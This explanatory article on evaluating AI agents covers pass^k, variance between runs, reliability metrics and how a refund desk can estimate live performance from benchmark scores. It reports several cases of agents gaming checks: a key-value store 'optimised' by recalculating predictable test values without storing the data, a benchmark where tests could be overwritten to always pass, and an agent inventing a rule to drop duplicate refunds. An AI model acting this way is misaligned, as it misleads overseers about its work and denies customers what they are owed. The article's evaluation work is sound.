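where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

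Take a task that an agent solves in 6 of 8 runs:

- pass^1 = 6/8 = 0.75, the ordinary success rate.
- pass^4 = 15/70 = 0.21. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes.
- pass@4 = 1. A group of four without a success would need four failures, and there were only two.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that for one task with independent runs, pass^k is p^k, where p is the chance of success. Substituting an estimate of p gives a result that is too high on average, because an overestimate raises p⁴ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. With an estimate of 0.75, this shortcut gives 0.75⁴ = 0.32, while the counting formula, which doesn't have this bias, gives 0.21.

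With k = 8, the steady and the erratic agent look completely different:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Erratic | 0.75 | 0.10 | almost 1 |

pass@k suits a search for one good solution, provided that a person or program can recognise it and throw the other attempts away at no cost. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one valid proof. The checker has to be sound, though. If an agent submits ten patches to an incomplete set of tests, it also gets ten chances for a wrong patch to pass.

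pass^k suits unattended service, such as a refund desk where nobody looks at a payment before it leaves. It is a strict measure, and easy to misread. A pass^8 of 0.10 doesn't mean that 90% of customers are badly served, since the erratic agent still helps three in four. It means that if eight customers make the same request, there is a 10% chance that all eight get the right result.

### From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5

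In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its retail runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which is why pass^8 can't be calculated from the average success rate alone.

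In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of repeated runs. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, which include changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and giving employees access to software. Programs check the final records for missing, wrong and extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, and its pass^20, the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded, was 47.5%. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the two models is 9 points on a single run and 30 points when all 20 runs have to succeed.

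The two measures can differ widely. The small model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% on every attempt. Requiring success in all 20 is demanding, since an agent with a 97% chance of success on each attempt at a task would manage it only 54% of the time.

An agent with a near-perfect pass@3 score can still fail on some runs. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a November study of 17 engineering-simulation tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 but 77.1% on pass^3. The best harness also depended on which measure the researchers used. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that pass^3 scores were typically one-third to one-half of pass@3 scores.

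### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it should always choose the likeliest word. In practice, the server's rounding errors vary with the number of other requests it is processing, and this occasionally changes a word. The agent may then open a different file first and end up with a different repair.

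In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed once and failed once when the same model attempted them twice at temperature 0.

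When single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of four points. If both agents run every task five times, the gap that chance can easily produce shrinks to about two points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend working out in advance how many runs a test needs to detect the hoped-for improvement.

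An agent can score about the same on every run while solving some different tasks each time. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

pass^k can hide such changes too, because it is also an average over tasks. An update that repairs five tasks and breaks five others may leave it unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs of each task before and after a change. The shop's manager would want this comparison if a new model got better at address changes and worse at refunds.

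### The Princeton reliability study

Success on every run is only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
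| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded requests, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | The agent's stated confidence against its actual results |
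| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

The study covered 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. The tasks were GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 airline tasks were left out because earlier reviewers had found errors in them. For the robustness tests, the researchers made 20% of tool calls fail and wrote five rewordings of each request.

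The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

C_out = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. The steady agent has a p̂ of either 1 or 0 on every task, so each task contributes 1 and the agent scores 1. The erratic agent has a p̂ of 0.75, which gives (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25. A task that succeeds exactly half the time contributes 0. (An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in this calculation, which the conference version corrects.)

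Five runs are too few to measure this precisely. The erratic agent will sometimes succeed in all five by luck and look perfectly consistent on that task. Over many tasks it would score about 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the metric somewhat overstates how consistent erratic agents are.

For the overall score, Rabanser and colleagues average three of the four dimensions with equal weight:

R = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

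Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but R rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most agents recovered well from failed tools, but rewording a request still caused some to fail, especially on GAIA.

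Predictability improved in one respect, as newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, most clearly for the Claude models. On GAIA, however, newer models were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An agent that correctly predicts it will fail one task in five is of limited help to the shop if it can't identify which tasks to check.

### Did reliability really rise less than accuracy?

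The weighting partly explains the result. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency, which is one of three parts of R, so it determines only a ninth of R. If the erratic agent became perfectly steady, R would rise by 0.75 / 9, or about 0.08. Two of the three robustness metrics, which make up another two-ninths of R, were already near their maximum for most models and could increase only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and advise readers to look at the metrics that matter for their own use.

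Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent improves in ways that benefit customers. If an agent that is equally likely to succeed on every task improves from a 20% success rate to 60%, its outcome consistency drops from 0.36 to 0.04, because it used to fail on most runs and now its results vary more between runs. Its pass^5 rises from almost zero to 8%.

The comparison between old and new models wasn't quite even, either. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. This may have made some newer models look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions. Also, 26 airline tasks are too few to show a modest trend clearly.

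None of this accounts for the low outcome consistency of all 15 models, so evidence from other tasks and newer models is useful. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents find the causes of software failures, running each case three times with the model Luna and three times with the stronger model Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The stronger model improved reliability more than it increased the share of cases solved at least once, the opposite of the Princeton pattern.

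The business tasks tested by Li and colleagues allow a further check, because outcome consistency follows from a model's average success rate a and the standard deviation s of its success rates across tasks:

C_out = (2a − 1)² + 4s²

Multiplying each published standard error by √507 gives s. The results, calculated here from the published figures, are:

| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency |
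|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0.89 |

Mistral-Large-3 has the highest consistency in the table because it nearly always fails, so consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have averages about a point apart, but Claude Opus 5 is far more consistent, which a company comparing only averages would miss.

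OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had a lower success rate than GPT-5.4 but was much more consistent. Anthropic's newer model doubled the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and was slightly more consistent. The Princeton finding therefore seems right for its combined score, its two benchmarks and models up to spring 2026, but it isn't a general rule. The strongest models of late 2026 can be quite consistent on business tasks, but accuracy is a poor predictor of which ones are consistent.

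Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because current agents are far from perfect. They accept that a perfect agent would not need one, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both fail about a third of the time, which supports their view of current agents.

### Why severity stays out of the average

The study reports safety separately from R. Its safety score is

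1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Suppose an agent wipes the customer database in 1% of its runs and otherwise behaves perfectly. It scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its runs also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, the wiped databases would lower it by 0.0025, which a slightly steadier running cost could make up for.

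Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The shop could reject any agent that pays a stranger during testing, whatever its other scores. The example also shows that the safety score is too coarse for this purpose, so the manager should read the list of serious violations as well.

On τ-bench, the most frequent violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and serious cases were rare. But each model had only 130 ordinary runs, five on each of 26 tasks, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of not appearing in them. The results also depend on GPT-4o, now an old model, which judged which actions were violations and how serious they were.

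### When the harness fails

A run can also fail because the harness crashes, runs out of time or never hands over the result. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) combined four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks and ran every task four times. It calls a run clean if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can evaluate, whether correct or not.

The harness made a large difference on LOCA-Bench, a test of long tasks with many tools. With the model Kimi K2.7, the harness DeepAgents had runtime errors in 251 of 300 runs, mostly timeouts, and solved 8.3% of the tasks. With the same model, OpenAI's Codex CLI had six errors and solved 54.0%.

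No harness was best for every model. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% in the harness OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 32.2% in OpenCode and 36.1% in Codex CLI. The ranking of the two models changed with the harness, so a poor score often results from the combination of model and harness.

A clean run can still score poorly. On the office-work benchmark ClawMark, all of Kimi K2.7's runs in Codex CLI were clean, but it scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of its runs were clean and it scored 70.4. Conversely, in 25 runs on the SWE-bench tasks, the agent repaired the software and then ended abnormally. The official score counts these runs as successes, although in a live system someone might have to recover the patch by hand.

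Crashes don't explain most of the inconsistency between runs. On VitaBench, which simulates deliveries, shops and travel bookings, at least 98% of runs were free of crashes for every combination of model and harness. Even so, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in four attempts was 23 to 32 percentage points higher than the share they solved on an average attempt.

Time limits also affect the score. Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes per GAIA task and five per τ-bench task, so a slow agent could fail a task it would have solved a minute later. On ClawMark, Zhang and colleagues stopped the agent after 30 minutes on each turn, graded whatever it had done and moved on to the next simulated working day. A company whose customers will wait an hour, or only ten seconds, should expect a different success rate.

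Researchers also disagree on whether equipment failures should count. Zhang and colleagues include every scheduled run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 2026) exclude runs that failed because, for example, the test machine died or the account ran out of credit. Even without those runs, results varied between fail, partial success and pass over five attempts on 18 to 46% of their 108 professional tasks, depending on the agent.

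Counting crashed runs as failures can lower a score considerably. If 10 of 100 runs crash and 81 of the other 90 succeed, the agent scores 90% without the crashes and 81% with them. Leaving them out is fair when comparing models, as long as the model didn't cause them. If the shop plans to use the same harness, the 81% is more useful to it, because a customer whose refund stalls gets no money, whichever part failed.

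## Estimating performance in a live system from a benchmark score

Suppose the manager of the shop's refund desk is considering an agent that scored 60% on a benchmark of refund conversations. The benchmark and all the figures for this shop are imaginary and only illustrate the method. She wants to know how many of her 1,000 monthly requests the agent would handle properly. She can work towards an answer in four steps: audit the benchmark, correct the score for the grader's mistakes, write down what success means at her desk, and test the agent on her own cases.

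Before she starts, the manager has to check which agent the score belongs to. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores that compare models inside one fixed harness from scores that compare complete agents, whose developers could tune everything. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 business tasks based on companies' own requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex harness. The manager therefore reruns the benchmark in the harness she plans to use. The agent scores 60% again, and she now has a record of every run, which she needs for the second step.

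### Step 1: audit the benchmark

The audit that exposed τ-bench's do-nothing problem also produced a list of questions for judging any benchmark. Zhu and colleagues call it the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and it has three parts:

- Task validity. Does each task start from a clean environment? Can the agent reach the stored answers? Do the outside services it needs stay available? Does a known correct solution pass?
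- Outcome validity. The questions depend on the grader. For a string search, can an agent pass by listing every possible answer? For software tests, how much of the code do they run? For a database comparison, does the target include every good outcome, and does the program also check records that should stay the same?
- Reporting. Do the builders publish the tasks and the harness, give the statistical uncertainty, compare the agent with simple baselines, and estimate how much the known flaws change the scores?

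Seven of the ten benchmarks in the audit had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in their reporting, and eight included no acknowledgment of their weaknesses.

These counts don't measure how wrong a score is. The faults in WebArena raised scores by about five points at most. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work, because it could overwrite the tests in a password-protected archive without the password and substitute one that always passes. The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, so a fatal flaw lowers the total by as much as a trivial one. The audit also covers only benchmarks that were prominent up to March 2025, and their builders may have repaired them since, so it is safer to ask the questions of the current version than to rely on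 the audit's results.

Answering the questions can uncover faults that a benchmark's own builders missed. Some of the same researchers had built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the grader checked for this attack by looking for the pause command in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without running, so a failed attack could count as a success. Correcting this check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

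A buyer with little time can learn a lot by running the whole benchmark twice, once with an agent that does nothing and once with a correct solution to every task. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task to show that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct solution.

The manager's benchmark has 520 tasks. The correct solution fails 20 of them, mostly because the stored refund uses an old price, so she removes those. The agent passes 300 of the remaining 500, which is still 60%. The agent that does nothing passes 150, all requests that the shop should refuse. She keeps these tasks because an agent can do them well or badly, but she now knows that a pass doesn't show which it did.

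Neither run shows how the grader treats work that is nearly right. To find out, she can give the grader a few runs with one deliberate mistake each, such as a refund of the right amount to the wrong card.

### Step 2: correct for the grader's mistakes

Let p be the share of runs that the agent really did properly. The grader accepts a share s of the good runs and a share f of the bad ones. The pass rate q that it reports is then

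q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the benchmark's grader accepts 98% of good runs and 40% of bad ones. With q = 0.60, s = 0.98 and f = 0.40,

p = (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) ≈ 0.34

The agent did about a third of the tasks properly, not three-fifths, and roughly 130 of its 300 passes were false.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, but it works for any grader that passes or fails a run. The paper also shows that the raw score is too high when the true success rate p is below f / (f + 1 − s), and too low when p is above it. Here that threshold is 0.40 / 0.42, or about 95%, so this grader's raw score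 is too high for all but nearly perfect agents.

### Finding s and f by hand

To estimate s and f, the manager draws 150 of the 500 runs at random. Two experienced employees grade each one without seeing the program's verdict, and then settle their disagreements:

| Employees' verdict | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done properly | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Not done properly | 40 | 60 | 100 |

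The first row gives s = 49/50 = 0.98, and the second gives f = 40/100 = 0.40. A common mistake is to divide down the column instead, which gives 49/89, or 55%. That is the share of passes that were good, and it doesn't belong in the formula.

Two people should grade each run because one will miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. Two reviewers independently read the same 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

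The corrected 34% has a wide 95% interval, from about 20% to 48%. This comes from Lee and colleagues' formula, which combines the uncertainty from the 500 runs with that from the hand-graded sample. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from f, so if the manager has time to grade more runs, she should look for more bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, for example ten good runs and ten bad ones, to find out where further grading would help most.

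The employees' grades also give an estimate on their own. They judged 50 of the 150 runs good, which is 33%, with an interval from about 26% to 41%. The manager should use this estimate for the current batch, because the grader is so lenient that the correction adds more uncertainty than it removes. The correction becomes useful when the same agent does another 2,000 tasks and nobody has time to read them. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the new tasks are harder, as long as the grader's error rates depend only on whether a run is good or bad.

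Repairing the grader is better still. Suppose 30 of the 40 false passes in the sample were requests the shop should refuse, where the agent gave no reason or promised money that never came. A check on the agent's message would catch them, lowering f to 0.10 and the raw score to about 40%. Even a reader who didn't know about the correction would then be off by only six points.

The formula can also fail. If the grader accepts good and bad runs equally often, the denominator is zero. If q is below f, the result is negative, which usually means that s and f came from runs unlike the ones being graded. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although people who read them found 23 defects. The measured defect rate was therefore zero, which the formula cannot scale up.

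The language model behind that check did record a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for mistakes in the cart or in the order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The pass or fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the form. Anyone who inherits a grader can look for such gaps by tracing one known failure through to the final score.

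### Why correction factors don't multiply

A reader who can't grade runs by hand may want to use published studies to correct a benchmark score. For example, maintainers in METR's study would not merge many of the patches that passed the tests, and τ-bench's agent did worse with real people than with most simulated customers. But turning each finding into a factor and multiplying the score by all of them may give a misleading estimate.

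One problem with multiplying the factors is that they can overlap. Suppose that out of 100 runs that passed, a stricter program rejects 20 and customers reject 40. Multiplying gives 100 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 good runs. But if the customers' 40 include all of the program's 20, there are 60 good runs, and if the two groups don't overlap, there are 40. The manager can't tell from the separate totals which number is right.

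A grader's error rates also vary from one agent to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − f for the same model judge on answers by two models. On biology questions, s − f was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

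For example, a second refund agent might also do 34% of the tasks properly but write more persuasive messages, so that the grader accepts 50% of its bad runs instead of 40%. It would then score 66%. If the manager corrects this score using the grader's error rates for the first agent, she gets (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.58, or about 45%, and wrongly concludes that the second agent is 11 points better. Fiedler recommends estimating s − f separately for each model, and sharing one set of error rates only if the estimates differ only slightly.

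Finally, studies count different things. Zhang and colleagues counted recurring patterns of error in one batch, individual defects in another and whole conversations in a third. They warn against combining the rates. A share of defects found can't be used as a share of bad runs accepted, because one bad run may contain several defects.

### From the benchmark's tasks to the shop's

A corrected score still describes the benchmark's mixture of tasks. The manager can adjust for this if she sorts the hand-graded runs by type of request and looks up how often each type reaches her desk:

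| Type of request | Done properly | Share of benchmark | Share of the shop's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 27 of 45 (60%) | 30% | 70% |
| Several items or an exchange | 15 of 60 (25%) | 40% | 20% |
| Request the shop should refuse | 8 of 45 (18%) | 30% | 10% |

With the shop's proportions, the estimate is

0.70 × 60% + 0.20 × 25% + 0.10 × 18% ≈ 49%

The agent should do better at the shop than on the benchmark, because the benchmark's builders chose mostly difficult cases. The 95% interval is wide, from about 39% to 59%. The calculation assumes that a simple refund on the benchmark is about as hard as a simple refund at the shop. It can't cover requests that the benchmark leaves out, such as those about parcels the carrier damaged.

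### Step 3: write down what success means in the live system

A good forecast of the benchmark's success rule may still be a poor forecast of what the shop wants. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explain this with two gaps:

- The requirement gap lies between what people want and what they have written down.
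- The model gap lies between the conditions assumed in the test and those in the real world. "Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model.

The main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value when the test read it.

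Both gaps were present here. The written requirements did not include a rule that the store must keep whatever its users put in, because nobody had thought it necessary. The test also used predictable values, whereas real users store photographs and addresses that no program can recalculate. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing, and adding it would not have made the test values more realistic.

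Agents can also widen the requirement gap by inventing rules. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests because it assumes the company wants that. A customer who bought two kettles and returned both would get only one refund.

One argument is that, in a system that is open and changing, nobody can prove that the written requirements capture everything people want or that the test environment includes everything that matters. People often recognise bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the rule in advance. A company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. However much detail testers add to their model of the world, they can't show from inside it that nothing important is missing. The argument doesn't apply to narrow, fixed problems. For a circuit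 that adds two 8-bit numbers, the requirement fits in one line and a program can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs, although neither covers heat or power use.

A third gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, occurs when the grader accepts work that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. Steps 1 and 2 address this gap, and better tests or a mathematical proof can in principle close it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar division. Its remedies for the other two gaps are to have people approve the written requirements and to correct assumptions about the environment with evidence from real use.

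The manager can't write a complete rule, but she can cover the parts that benchmarks usually leave out:

| Part of the rule | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The right amount goes to the card the customer paid with, or the customer gets a refusal with the correct reason |
| Forbidden changes | No payment to anyone else, no second refund for the same item, no change to another customer's records |
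| Time | A first reply within one minute and a decision within ten |
| Cost | At most $1 per request for the model and the tools |
| Escalation | A person decides refunds over $200 and any case where the customer's identity is in doubt |

Some of this is easy to turn into code. For instance, Anthropic's example refund task caps refunds at $100 and records the response time and the amount of text the model processes.

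When an agent escalates a task to a colleague, the handover is neither a success nor a failure. Counting every handover as a failure would lead the shop to favour agents that guess, while an agent that handed over all its work would score 100% if handovers counted as successes. The manager therefore counts four results separately: finished alone, handed over for a good reason, done wrongly, and serious error, meaning any of the forbidden changes.

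Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, argue for the same kind of separation. A run can end without completing its task, a task can be completed without keeping a promise to the customer, and keeping that promise can require more supervision than it was worth. They propose reporting the outcome, the agent's authority to act, the human work involved and several other judgments side by side instead of averaging them. They also propose that a required check with an unknown result should never count as passed. For example, if the agent can't confirm who the customer is, it should wait or ask a person. These proposals are sensible, but they are illustrated with invented cases and haven't yet been tested on a working service.

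### Step 4: test on the shop's own cases

Even a careful correction can't guarantee that results on one set of tasks carry over to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for planning, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and −0.13 for carrying out the work. The second figure is weak evidence because it is based on only 13 entries and is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is firmer and fairly encouraging, since a good public rank did predict a good hidden one, although public scores overestimated performance on the hidden tasks by an average of 11.3 points.

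The manager takes 300 of last year's requests at random and has an employee play each customer from the record. Two colleagues grade the runs by the new rule:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished alone, properly | 138 | 46% |
| Handed over for a good reason | 126 | 42% |
| Wrong, late or unfinished, but not serious | 36 | 12% |
| Serious error | 0 | 0% |

The 46% is close to the 49% she predicted. It is a little lower partly because the agent now has to hand off refunds above $200. With 300 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 52%.

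The zero in the last row is easier to misread. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 1%. She can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows ten payments to the wrong person in every 1,000 requests. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

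| Cases without a serious error | Rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A single serious error among the 300 cases would have raised the limit to about 1.6%. Running 100 cases three times each, as when measuring pass^k, doesn't replace running 300 different cases, because the smaller set is likely to include fewer of the unusual requests that could make the agent fail.

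The limit also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they catch half of them, 300 cases with no recorded serious errors rule out only error rates above about 2%. Zhang and colleagues' silent quality check shows that a count of zero can mislead, since its zero came from how the software was connected and had nothing to do with the quality of the orders.

The random sample should stay separate from any set of tasks based on known failures. Anthropic suggests that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those described in bug reports and complaints. Such a set can show whether an update has brought back an old fault, but it can't estimate the success rate on ordinary requests because its tasks weren't chosen to represent them.

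### Shadow use and limited use

Old requests leave out whatever has changed since last year, and employees playing customers know the system too well. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing the agent gradually, starting with replayed cases, then shadow use, then a small group of real users, and finally everyone.

In shadow use, the agent receives live requests and proposes an action, but an employee does the work. This tests the agent on current customers, with real gaps in the records and real tool failures, without the risk that its actions lose a customer money. The employee should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, because otherwise agreement may only mean that the employee followed the agent. Shadow use works less well for long conversations, because if the agent would have asked a different question from the employee's, nobody knows how the customer would have answered.

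Only limited live use shows how customers respond. The manager could send the agent 5% of requests, or about 50 a month, and let it pay refunds of up to $50. Even if every refund went to the wrong person, the shop would lose no more than $2,500 a month. As long as the payment system enforces that limit, it holds however unreliable the agent is. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, makes the same point about permissions and approval thresholds, and notes that telling an agent to be careful is not a security boundary.

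She should also decide in advance what would make her stop the trial, such as one payment to a stranger or customers waiting twice as long. Krentsel and colleagues add that after a failure the company should find out which document allowed it. If the agent refunds a gift card in cash and no rule forbade it, the shop has to change its rules as well as the agent.

### What companies do instead

Many companies do not use a benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in a pilot, and surveyed people working on 86 such systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Among the 31 survey respondents who described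 their methods, 74% had people check the agent's work and 52% used a language model as a judge, often together with people.

Benchmarks were hard to build for some teams because they work in regulated fields without public data, where collecting and labelling cases took months. Others adapt their agent for each client, so no single test fits. In insurance, a team may not learn that a decision was wrong until the company loses money or a patient's approval comes late. Many teams also limit the damage an agent can do by limiting how long it runs alone, and 68% of the surveyed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

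The study describes practice between April and November 2025, and its participants came mostly from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general or for late 2026. It also doesn't show whether teams with their own benchmarks end up with better agents.

An A/B test randomly assigns requests to two versions of an agent and compares the results. This is the fairest way to compare versions under live conditions, but for the refund desk it doesn't show whether either version is good enough, it exposes customers to the worse version while it runs, and it is slow to detect rare errors. If one version makes serious errors in 1% of cases and the other in 0.5%, the shop needs about 4,700 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 requests a month, that takes more than nine months, and the developer will probably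 have replaced both versions by then.

User feedback is quicker but one-sided. Customers complain when a refund is missing, but may not report being paid twice. People can also be satisfied with a conversation that failed, as the studies with real users found. Anthropic warns that a team relying on complaints can only react to faults, and has trouble telling a real decline from ordinary variation.

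Some companies keep their own tests. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how the video-editing company Descript replays real users' projects whenever it changes the model, and measures quality, cost, delay and errors in under six hours. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. When questions were chosen according to the agent's earlier answers, 200 questions, or 38.5% of the full set, were enough to come within about one percentage point of the full score on average. The team nevertheless chose a fixed selection of easy and hard questions for daily use because it was simpler to run. A small, well-chosen set can therefore track an agent from one version to the next at modest expense, but it can't establish how often the agent makes a rare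 and serious mistake.

### The estimate for the refund desk

If the trial confirms the results from the 300 cases, the manager can expect that of 1,000 requests a month, about 460 will be finished properly, 420 handed over and 120 done wrongly. She can't rule out as many as ten serious errors a month.

The agent's value to her depends on how much staff time it saves. Suppose a request takes an employee 10 minutes without the agent, 8 minutes if the agent hands it over, and 20 minutes if the agent handles it wrongly. The desk now needs 10,000 minutes a month. With the agent, 420 handovers and 120 wrongly handled requests would take 420 × 8 + 120 × 20 = 5,760 minutes, a saving of 42%.

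But somebody has to find the 120 bad cases among the 580 that the agent reports as finished. If an employee checks all 580 at 3 minutes each, the extra 1,740 minutes reduce the saving to 25%. The manager could check only refunds above $50 and accept some undetected errors on smaller ones.
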